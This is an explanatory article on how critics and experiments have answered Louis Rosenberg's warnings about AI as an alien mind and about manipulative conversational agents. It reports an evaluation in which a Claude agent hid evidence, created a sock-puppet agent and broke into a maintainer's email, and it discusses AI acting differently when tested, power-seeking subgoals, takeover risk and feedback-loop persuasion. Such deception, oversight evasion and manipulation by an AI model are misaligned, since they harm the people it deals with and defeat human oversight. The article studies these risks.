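# Reception and criticism of Louis Rosenberg's warnings about AI manipulation and AI as an alien mind

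## Rosenberg's two warnings and who has responded to them

Louis Rosenberg (born 1969) is an American engineer and entrepreneur. In the early 1990s, at the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory, he built Virtual Fixtures, one of the first augmented reality systems, which let users handle real and computer-generated objects side by side. He founded the virtual reality company Immersion in 1993 and filed a patent application on conversational advertising in 2005. Since 2014 he has run Unanimous AI, whose software links groups of people so that they reach joint judgements.

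Rosenberg has also publicly warned of two dangers from artificial intelligence. He says that advanced AI will be like an intelligent species arriving from space. He also says that conversational AI, software that talks with people by text, voice or an animated face, will manipulate them by tracking their reactions and adjusting to them during the conversation.

Rosenberg's warnings have received a fair amount of publicity but very little debate. Criticism that names him comes almost entirely from three people who have shared a stage with him, one of whom is his co-author. A far larger literature bears on his claims without mentioning him.

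### The alien warning

In a 2022 guest essay for VentureBeat, a technology news site, Rosenberg described the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds human cognition, as an alien species heading for Earth. He said some experts expected it within thirty years. He expects it to be self-aware and to put its own survival first, as every other intelligent species does.

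Rosenberg rejects the common assumption that engineers will build an artificial mind in our own image, and he points to how they make these systems. They feed huge amounts of data to simple algorithms rather than writing rules that make a machine think like a person. The algorithms adjust their own parameters millions of times until an intelligence emerges, with inner workings too complex for anyone to follow. In his view, training on records of human behaviour teaches a system about humans but does not make it human. Its smile and laugh would be a façade, and the mind behind them might exist mostly in the cloud and perceive the world through sensors all over the planet.

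This leads him to the arrival-mind paradox, which holds that an alien intelligence built on Earth is more dangerous than one from space. The label echoes his 2020 book *Arrival Mind*. Visitors from space would have to learn about us from scratch, while a mind built here would know from its first day how to read our faces, anticipate our decisions and sway our opinions. Yet, he argues, we would dread the visitors and feel a kind of kinship with the mind built in a laboratory. The paradox concerns only what that mind would know about us. The essay relies on the comparison with other species for the separate question of whether it would want anything at our expense.

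Rosenberg does not think anyone can stop AI from growing more powerful. He wants the comparison of AI to an alien to create urgency, and he would first regulate AI that monitors and manipulates the public, although he grants that developers mostly build such systems to improve advertising. The essay opens with a rival species and ends with AI manipulation, the subject of his other warning.

### The manipulation warning

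The fullest early statement is a short workshop paper, Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*. What he calls the AI manipulation problem arises when a system performs four steps:

1. It exerts some influence on an individual user.
2. It senses the user's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics to persuade the user more effectively.
4. It repeats the first three steps to build up its influence.

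Rosenberg remarks that humans usually call this a conversation. His diagram of it comes from control theory, the engineering of feedback loops. Suppose a homeowner sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. If the thermometer reads 18, the thermostat detects the gap and turns on the heating, then checks the temperature again. In Rosenberg's version, a person replaces the house. The target is whatever a corporate sponsor or a state wants that person to buy or believe, the sensor picks up the person's reactions, and an AI agent replaces the thermostat, adjusting its arguments instead of the heat.

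A car dealer's AI sales agent, set to sell the more expensive model, might start by describing the engine. If the customer hesitates and then mentions the price, the agent can switch to monthly payments, whereas a brochure can't adapt. The agent can stay with that subject if the customer responds well, or try safety if not. It can also store the result, so that the next agent to meet this customer can begin with monthly payments, even when selling something else entirely.

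Rosenberg addresses the objection that a good human salesperson already does most of this. He expects the machine to perceive more. It would analyse the customer's voice for emotion and use a webcam to track facial expressions, eye movements and pupil dilation, as well as fleeting expressions and changes in skin colour too faint for a human to notice. It would probably start with personal data about the customer and learn over time whether facts, emotional appeals or appeals to their insecurities work best. He cites DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego, as evidence that machines can be strategic.

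These are all forecasts, and the paper reports no experiment on persuasion. The thermostat comparison also makes the agent's task look easier than it is. A thermostat controls the temperature that its thermometer measures, but an agent that measures a person's pupils with a camera still has to guess whether the person is being persuaded.

Rosenberg proposes a ban on "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes. As an example, he suggests barring platforms from tracking emotional reactions through voice, face or other biometric signals. This example is much narrower than the principle. It would not have stopped the agent from using the car buyer's objection to the price, which the buyer stated in plain words. A ban on the whole loop would cover that case, but regulators would then have to distinguish persuasion from the ordinary adjusting that a tutor or a helpful assistant does,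 and the paper offers no test for that.

### From the screen to the glasses

In January 2026, he extended the loop to augmented reality eyewear. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) imagines a man in a coffeehouse wearing AI-powered glasses. While the man looks away, the system adds a photorealistic couple chatting at the next table. When a slight smile or a change in his pupils shows that he is listening, the couple start discussing the car they have just bought. His attention rises when they mention the engine, so they keep talking about performance. It fades when they mention the sound system, so they drop the subject. The man steers a sales pitch without speaking or knowing that there is one. This goes further than the 2023 version, where the target at least took part in the dialogue.

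Rosenberg also lists seven advantages that such an agent would have over a person. Four concern information: it has the user's personal details, it can read emotions while showing only invented ones, it remembers which tactics worked, and it can draw on more facts than anyone could check in the moment. Two concern ability: it is trained in persuasion and has stronger reasoning. The last is authority, since people who believe the machine is smarter may stop thinking critically about its advice. To address these advantages, he wants regulation to go beyond the ban on feedback loops. He proposes limits on storing behavioural data and on emotional profiling, visible marks on virtual advertising, and a ban on avatars that borrow the user's own facial features to gain trust.

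The same month, Rosenberg wrote an essay for the website Big Think, "Do AI models reason or regurgitate?", about whether AI models can reason. His warning about AI as an alien mind assumes that they can. His warning about manipulation depends less on that assumption, because a system that only recombined its training text might still sell cars.

The alien-mind warning also locates the danger in the machine itself, as a rival with interests of its own, while the manipulation warning is about a company or government setting the target for a machine that has no interests. Rosenberg made this distinction himself in a February 2024 podcast interview, Voices of VR's *“Our Next Reality” Book Debates Future of XR + AI*. He said of manipulative systems, "The sentience will come from whoever controls them." He put self-aware AI a decade or two away and called the near-term risks his bigger concern.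 Someone can therefore reject the alien-mind warning entirely without rejecting the one about manipulation, and his co-author comes close to doing so.

### Press and policy outlets

Most of the published response comes from outlets that relay the warnings. In September 2022, Politico's Derek Robertson published a newsletter under the headline "The most dangerous tool of persuasion" about the metaverse, the hoped-for network of shared virtual worlds. Outlook India and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, have also carried the warnings. Rosenberg wrote other pieces himself, including the VentureBeat essay and a February 2023 article in Barron's on the manipulation problem. He also wrote and produced a short film, *Privacy Lost* (2023), in which a family in a restaurant wear AI glasses and each member sees a different virtual server, who reads their expressions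 and talks them into spending more. These publications and the film show that the warnings have reached an audience, but they don't provide independent support for the claims.

### Graylin and *Our Next Reality*

Alvin Wang Graylin, then a vice president at the headset maker HTC, wrote *Our Next Reality* (2024) with Rosenberg as a debate in which Graylin took the optimistic side. In the Voices of VR interview about the book, they agreed that AGI is coming soon but disagreed about what it will be like. Graylin expects a superintelligence to grow more compassionate as it learns more. If machines do overtake us, he said, we should accept them as our children and hope that they pay for the retirement home. He worries more about an early, half-formed AGI that bad actors could misdirect.

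Rosenberg called this anthropomorphism. He argued that a machine that emulates our culture well need not resemble us underneath, and that it might strip away the atmosphere because its solar panels would work better without one. Being made by humans would not make it any safer than a creature from outer space. Graylin replied that a machine that clever would use fusion and not need the sunlight. He also said that its conduct would depend on its objective, and that a machine built to understand the universe would have reason to keep humans around as a source of information. The second reply is better because it counters the assumption that any superintelligence must compete with us. But it depends on someone choosing the objective well and making sure the machine keeps to it, and Rosenberg regards control over a self-aware machine as wishful thinking. Graylin conceded that both sides were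 speculating.

Rosenberg and Graylin hardly differed on manipulation. Graylin called it a major, fast-approaching problem, and also named job losses and new weapons as problems.

Kent Bye, who hosts the Voices of VR podcast, wrote in his review that Rosenberg and Graylin's book "starts to go off the rails" when it reaches superintelligence. He also wrote that its for-and-against format leaves out other futures, including one in which AGI never arrives. When he raised that possibility in the interview, Rosenberg answered that he and Graylin both thought AGI was coming.

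### The Augmented World Expo debates

Bye, Graylin and Rosenberg met again on 12 June 2025 at Augmented World Expo (AWE), a trade event for virtual and augmented reality, joined by Leslie Shannon, head of trend and innovation scouting at Nokia. The programme, AWE's *Socratic Style Debate on the Future of Immersive Tech* (2025), described the session as an exploration of ideas. Bye's transcript, *Socratic Debate on Future of AI & XR from AWE 2025 Panel* (2025), contains the most direct challenge to the manipulation warning.

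Shannon asked Rosenberg whether no human had ever misled him, and pointed out that TikTok influencers already turn people against vaccines just by being trusted. Rosenberg replied that an influencer records one video for everybody, whereas an AI agent would watch each viewer and change its pitch to suit. This adaptation is what is new in his warning, but only experiments on persuasion can settle how much it adds.

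Shannon also argued that the public punishes companies that overstep, and cited the fall in Tesla's share price after Elon Musk's work in government. Rosenberg accepted that pressure for safety would have to come from the bottom up. But her example doesn't fit his fear well, because Musk's conduct was widely reported, while the man in the coffeehouse doesn't know that anyone is selling him a car.

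According to Bye's transcript, Graylin agreed with "almost everything" Rosenberg said about what the technology could do, and called for government to step in. He blamed advertising. If it still pays for the internet of the future, he said, Rosenberg's problem will happen, so the business model has to be abandoned. Rosenberg thought this too narrow, since a state seeking political influence could use the tool in the same way.

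Bye shared part of the fear, saying that avatars using data from mass profiling would undermine people's self-determination. But he also argued, following Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con*, that "AI" is a marketing term that makes software look more capable than it is, and that predictions of doom add to the same hype as predictions of utopia.

This disagreement became the main subject in 2026. AWE's *Socratic Style Debate on the Future of Immersive Tech* (2026) billed the rematch on 18 June as a chance to find out whether opinions had changed. Shannon and Graylin argued for AI, and Rosenberg and Bye argued against it. The detailed account is Bye's own write-up of roughly 30,000 words for Voices of VR (2026), so it is one debater's version. Bye says that Shannon recommended "cognitive fitness" to people who worry that AI will dull their minds, while he recommended avoiding AI.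 He called it unethical to use the big companies' language models, because of how the companies obtain their data and because US law puts so few limits on harmful uses. Shannon and Graylin agreed with him that AI should be a common good, but he complains that they gave no details of how to achieve this.

Bye disagreed more sharply with Rosenberg, his own debate partner. Rosenberg and Graylin both maintained that language models now contain internal models of the world, and that the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper is out of date. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in that paper that a language model strings words together by probability, without understanding their meaning. Bye holds that nobody has answered this argument. Rosenberg called him an "AI denialist", and Bye wrote that the two-against-two debate often felt like three against one. In 2024 Bye had said that Rosenberg stopped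 short of being a doomer, but in the Voices of VR write-up he calls him "a bit of" one and notes that Rosenberg runs an AI company despite opposing AI.

Both partners oppose AI, but Rosenberg fears it because it works so well, while Bye fears what companies and governments will do with it even where it works badly. Bye's scepticism counts against the warning about an alien mind, which assumes that AI has a real mind, but it hardly weakens the warning about manipulation through a feedback loop, because a feedback loop can work without understanding, as a thermostat does.

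Bye borrows an argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a hundred words, that is about 37 per cent, and it keeps shrinking as the answer grows. Bye infers that feedback and control mechanisms may make no difference to a system with such a model inside it. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. In his closing remarks in Voices of VR, Bye himself limits the charge to models "without empirical feedback loops", and Rosenberg is describing a system that has a feedback loop. A persuader can also get its facts wrong and still succeed with a listener who does not check them.

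## Is "alien mind" an apt comparison for AI?

Rosenberg has told the alien story several times since 2020, with small changes. Together, the versions make up an argument with five steps:

1. Advanced AI will be a mind, with a sense of self and a will.
2. That mind will be unlike ours.
3. It will have interests of its own and put them ahead of ours.
4. It will know us intimately.
5. We should therefore prepare for it as we would for an arrival from space.

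The argument depends mostly on the claim about interests, because a strange mind that knew us well but had no aims in conflict with ours would give us little to prepare for.

In a November 2023 essay for the research centre Imagining the Digital Future, Rosenberg predicted that AI would probably be superintelligent and sentient by 2040. By sentience he means a sense of self that gives a system subjective experiences and the ability to pursue its own will. He doesn't think larger versions of today's language models will become sentient. He thinks engineers would need new designs, and he finds the most promising lead in the attention schema theory of Michael Graziano at Princeton.

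According to the theory, brains evolved to model what other creatures are attending to, and to treat those creatures as having intentions. An animal that spots a lion in the grass, for example, needs to know whether the lion is watching it or a deer. The theory holds that the brain also models its own shifting attention and personifies that too, which produces the impression of a self that wants things. A machine with such a model might form the same impression. Rosenberg grants that this is only one theory among many. It also supports only part of his argument, because a machine could have a sense of self without wanting anything we would mind.

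### The friendly face

The comparison works best as a warning against judging AI by its manner. In his 2022 version for Big Think, Rosenberg predicts that we will teach AI to say things like "puppies are cute" whether or not it has that feeling. We judge strangers by their faces and voices, which works fairly well among humans. But a company chooses an AI's face and voice to please its customers. Whether the AI has a rival mind or no mind, its warm manner therefore reflects the company's taste in design and reveals very little about what the system will do.

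Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, also compares AI to an alien. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reports him saying at a London festival in September 2023 that people would be terrified to hear of an alien species arriving in five years, and that this one was coming from California. His argument is a little different from Rosenberg's because it starts from the fact that AI can make decisions. No earlier tool could do this, and even the bombing of Hiroshima was decided by a human. Harari's aliens might be nice and might even cure cancer, but they would still take away our control of the world. His argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the aliens want. He would also forbid AI to pose as human, which directly addresses the worry about AI's friendly face.

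### Does the comparison make AI too human?

Rosenberg insists that AI will be nothing like us. Yet in his talk at TEDxKC, a Kansas City speaking event, he described what would happen "if it behaves anything like we do". In the passage that Startland News quoted, he said it would put its own interests first, at the expense of every other creature it met. His only reason here for expecting selfishness was that humans are selfish. This is anthropomorphism, the mistake he later accused Graylin of making.

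The Big Think essay draws on a wider sample, claiming that every intelligent creature puts itself first, "from the simplest of insects to the mightiest of whales". These examples help the comparison less than they seem to, because insects and whales both come from natural selection, which weeds out animals that neglect their own survival and reproduction, and nobody breeds language models that way. Insects are also an awkward example, since a worker honeybee dies when it stings a mammal in defence of the hive. The TEDxKC talk held up honeybees as better group decision-makers than humans.

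Rosenberg himself has become less certain. In 2023 he wrote that a sentient AI would "almost certainly" put its interests ahead of ours. In late 2025, while discussing creativity in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, he wrote that "we just don't know if AI systems will develop internal drives".

A better argument that AI could become a rival doesn't depend on a comparison with animals. Suppose a company gives a capable system the goal of winning as many contracts as possible. The system can't win contracts once someone has switched it off, and money, computing power and access to other machines would help it win more. If it plans well, staying switched on and gathering resources will therefore become subgoals, even though nobody has built in a survival instinct. The same holds for almost any other goal. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a talk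 in which Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, makes this argument. He expects AI systems to develop subgoals of power and self-preservation, which could lead them to treat humans as obstacles.

This argument doesn't require sentience either, just as a chess program can defend its king without feeling fear. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on people's ratings of its answers, leaves consciousness out of his definition of an AI takeover. He described a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. He was speaking at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length.

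Christiano also gave an example of a goal turning a person into an obstacle. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), it came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent, trying to complete an assigned challenge, posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When the human who maintained the code stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent deceived a person to complete a task, with no sign that its own survival was a factor, though one episode in an evaluation can't show that AI will seek lasting power.

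So the argument survives, but rivalry now depends on which goals a system picks up in training and how far it will go to reach them, rather than on intelligence alone. Developers have some influence over both. Rosenberg's remedy also seems misdirected. He wants a worldwide ban on research that pushes AI towards sentience until we know much more about the outcome. If the danger comes from goals, a system with no inner life could be developed without breaking that ban and still be dangerous. Rosenberg touches on this better argument in his 2023 essay, when he asks what chance we would have against systems whose "goals are misaligned with ours", but he puts more emphasis on the will and the sense of self.

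### An alien that we make and test

Unlike visitors from space, AI systems are built by companies that train them on human writing and test them before release. Rosenberg answers the point about training by saying that we are building AI "to know humans, not to be human".

A biologist can certainly know wolves without becoming one. But developers don't train a language model to study human writing from a distance. They train it to produce the next word that a person would have written, which is closer to how an understudy learns a part. Something partly human might come out of that, and Rosenberg asserts that it won't without showing why. (A partly human mind need not be a comfort. People have written a great deal about lying and ambition, much of it from experience.)

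Rosenberg also argues, in what he calls the arrival-mind paradox, that AI's familiarity with humans makes it more dangerous than an alien mind from space. This is only partly right, because knowing someone's weaknesses can help a doctor treat them as well as help a swindler exploit them. Humans can also become familiar with AI, since developers can copy an AI system, stop it and look inside it, which nobody could do to the crew of a starship.

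For Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, the most important difference between AI and an alien mind is testing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a system must perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important.

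That answers the concern about a stupid robot, but not about a clever one. In another of his Toronto lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect deception as well as commit it. Neither side has shown whether detection or deception will improve faster.

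An AI system can behave better during tests without anyone programming it to, which the alien image captures and a comparison with ordinary products tends to miss. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

### Two rival pictures

Two influential accounts of AI reject the alien picture altogether. Both are general arguments, and neither is a reply to Rosenberg.

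In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses a vast number of facts about costs and wants into one usable figure, and a large model does something similar with human writing, losing detail on the way. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. We see a character in the chatbot because people have always used characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to think about things too large to picture.

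On this view, Rosenberg is wrong from the start because AI has no mind and therefore no interests. Its seemingly alien output is made of our own words, and it has knowledge of us only in the sense that a library does. Societies should prepare for it as they did for print and markets, with institutions such as libel law and deposit insurance. Farrell and colleagues agree with Rosenberg that AI's human manner is a façade, but he thinks it hides a rival, while they think it hides many human authors.

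Their account explains where a model's contents come from better than it explains what AI now does. In March 2025 they wrote that large models simply sample and generate text and images, and that systems with the capacities of real agents were still very far off, though possible in principle. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But unlike a library catalogue, the Claude agent invented someone to vouch for it, and systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month in 2026. Such systems act in pursuit of goals, whether or not they have motives of their own. This doesn't make them sentient, so it supports the goal-based version of Rosenberg's argument but not his original.

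Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they reject treating it as "akin to a separate species". Rosenberg describes AI as a rival for humanity's place at the top of the "intellectual food chain". They doubt that such a chain exists, because nobody has a single scale for ranking the intelligence of different species. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but technology lets them alter the climate. AI would likewise need access to money, machines and institutions before it could threaten anyone, and people can limit that access through audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. They also predict that, even with its intimate knowledge of people, AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading them to act against their own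 interests.

Their strongest objection is that preparing for AI as a common enemy calls for central control over it, which they fear would concentrate power in the companies and governments most able to misuse it. They also class a catastrophe from misaligned AI as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth until further measurements settled the matter. Rosenberg's proposals, however, are mostly milder than his imagery. Keeping humans in charge of critical decisions and outlawing manipulative systems would also make sense if AI were a normal technology, and only his ban on sentience research depends on seeing AI as an alien mind.

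Rosenberg disputes the view that AI is just a tool. In Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs are not Jobs-ian bicycles of the mind*, he says that a tool amplifies what a person puts into it, whereas a wearable AI also acts on the person, forming a feedback loop around them. He calls such a device a prosthetic and the AIs in it outsiders that the wearer doesn't control. The distinction is useful, but because the company that runs the device may control it, the argument supports his warning about manipulation and not his warning about AI as an alien mind.

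The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claims that control without alignment is enough and that speculative risks deserve lower priority. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) defends his and Kapoor's framework as correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take this possibility seriously, but that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in their tests. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) introduced Narayanan by asking whether AI is a "kind of 'alien mind'" or something more normal.

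### Denialism and exaggeration

Rosenberg thinks the public exaggerates in the other direction. In his Big Think essay *The rise of AI denialism* (2025), he argued that people who dismiss AI's output as "slop" and its growth as a bubble are in denial, the first stage of grief, because they can't face the prospect that humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy".

In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, January 2026), the lawyer Richard Stevens objects that Rosenberg names nobody who holds the views he attacks. He also points out that Rosenberg confuses denialism, the rejection of established facts, with denial, a way of coping with bad news. Evidence that people find AI frightening doesn't show that they have their facts wrong. Stevens calls the denialist label "poisoning the well" because it discredits critics before anyone has heard them, and he worries that name-calling will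 crowd out joint work on safeguards.

Stevens is a fellow of a Discovery Institute centre that promotes human exceptionalism, so he has a stake in the larger question, but his points about the reasoning are sound. Diagnosing critics with grief doesn't refute their arguments. Rosenberg did later apply the label to a named critic, Bye, but that doesn't answer Bye's arguments either. The political scientist Yascha Mounk makes a similar charge more carefully. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he names the outlets he has in mind, including *The New York Times* and NPR, and separates three degrees of denialism, beginning with articles that portray AI as incompetent.

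Rosenberg was right about AI's progress, though. Stevens objects to how he argued but offers no evidence that AI had stalled, and the mathematical results of 2026 make the claim that it had hit a wall hard to defend. If anything, Rosenberg's forecasts were cautious. In 2022 he wrote of an alien mind arriving in twenty or thirty years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three, unless the industry slows down.

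No one can now dismiss the danger itself as one entrepreneur's fancy. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He told his Toronto audience that the risk over three years would be "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible. These are one expert's judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can yet attach a meaningful number to such a risk. But Christiano's warning is at least as grave as Rosenberg's, and it requires only systems that pursue the wrong goals and that people can't stop. Rosenberg exaggerates when he adds that the AI would be a conscious creature, sure to put itself first.

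## Does AI persuade better than people, and by the means Rosenberg describes?

Experiments can test Rosenberg's warning about manipulation, unlike his warning about an alien mind, but his 2023 paper reported no such experiment. He cited research on reading emotions from fleeting expressions and facial colour, but reading an emotion is very different from changing a belief. DeepNash, his example of a strategic machine, bluffed by moving game pieces and did not have to persuade anyone through conversation.

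When people doubted that AI would match human persuaders, Rosenberg replied that companies would probably train it in sales tactics and psychology. General-purpose models now need only a suitable prompt to persuade better than human experts, at least in writing. There is much less evidence that they persuade people by watching how they react.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest so far between AI and human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans before collecting the data. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. A typical chat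 lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The researchers measured persuasion as the extra shift in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points (pp) on the 0 to 100 scale.

The researchers looked for people who might out-persuade the AI. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

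| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater. The most persuasive, a debater who had received extra coaching, had an effect of 9.9 pp, 4 pp less than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

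In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the share given by 6.6 percentage points and the AI by 21.3, a difference of about 15 pence per person. Canvassers usually talk rather than type, though, so they were probably less persuasive in a chat window than they would have been speaking.

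If superhuman persuasion means changing minds more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions, AI has achieved it in text chats between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and so might someone the listener already knows and trusts. Leslie Shannon's example of trusted TikTok influencers therefore remains untested. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own interests has also not been fully refuted, since giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against the giver's interests.

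### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades within months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked participants to rate their views again. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

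The persuasive effect declines more slowly over a few weeks. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 people published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

The fading of AI's persuasive effect is more reassuring about elections than about sales. A voter whom an AI persuades in spring may have returned to their earlier view by autumn, but a car buyer can sign the contract the same afternoon. Rosenberg's agent would also talk to the same person again and remember what worked last time. Nobody in these experiments faced a persuader that remembered them, and the 2026 team leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

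### Long messages full of claims

The simplest explanation for AI's lead is that it writes more, and faster. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by restricting the AI. They brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 pp before the coaching and 4.1 pp after it. When the researchers made a version of the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 pp.

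The researchers think the explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

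Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong. Of the seven advantages Rosenberg listed for a manipulative agent, its supply of facts that people can't check therefore has the most experimental support. This advantage doesn't require the machine to sense anything.

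Claim density probably isn't the whole explanation, however. The limits on the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages all at once, and a long message that arrives instantly also leaves the reader less time to think of objections. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that the debaters went from roughly three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 claims, yet did no better than they did.

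Telling a model to rely on information doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the prompt that had worked best in the 2025 *Science* study, which tells the model to argue with facts and evidence. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models much less persuasive. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people taking its side by about 17 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade and by about 13 with the information prompt.

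### What the feedback loop adds

Rosenberg's answer to Shannon rested on the AI's ability to adapt to each person, and the 2025 *Science* study is the best evidence for him. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effect of conversing with an AI to that of reading a 200-word persuasive message. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 pp more than the message did. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 pp, and a conversation moved them 3.6 pp more.

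In the study, conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as a 200-word text. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so some of the gain may come from seeing more arguments. A fairer comparison would show participants a full set of messages that the AI had written for somebody else, so that they read just as much but the messages aren't adapted to them.

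The same researchers tested personalisation, which means tailoring a message to facts known about its recipient. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included nine details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. On these figures, tailoring accounts for little of the persuasive effect, whereas Rosenberg had compared social media campaigns to buckshot and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles".

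This result is stronger evidence against the value of a personal file than against the feedback loop, because even a model with no file could respond to what the participant typed. The researchers' files also contained little information compared with what a large platform holds, and no record of which arguments had worked on that person before.

Another part of the study comes closer to Rosenberg's thermostat. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicted how much a possible reply would change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 pp to the 7.3 pp effect of two open models from Meta, one small and one large. For the leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 pp to an effect of 9.8 pp. Choosing replies for their likely effect on the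 listener therefore increased persuasion, but only slightly for the models that were already the most persuasive. The system also relied on predicted reactions, whereas Rosenberg's agent would measure the listener's actual reactions.

These results about means all concern opinions, but Rosenberg worries at least as much about what people will buy. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. They found no correlation between how far a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions, but it raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, the least of eight strategies. The best strategy, which let the AI choose and combine tactics during the conversation, raised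 it by 23.7 points. This suggests that adjusting tactics may help more with actions than with opinions, although the best single tactic came close, at 21.2 points.

### Voices and faces

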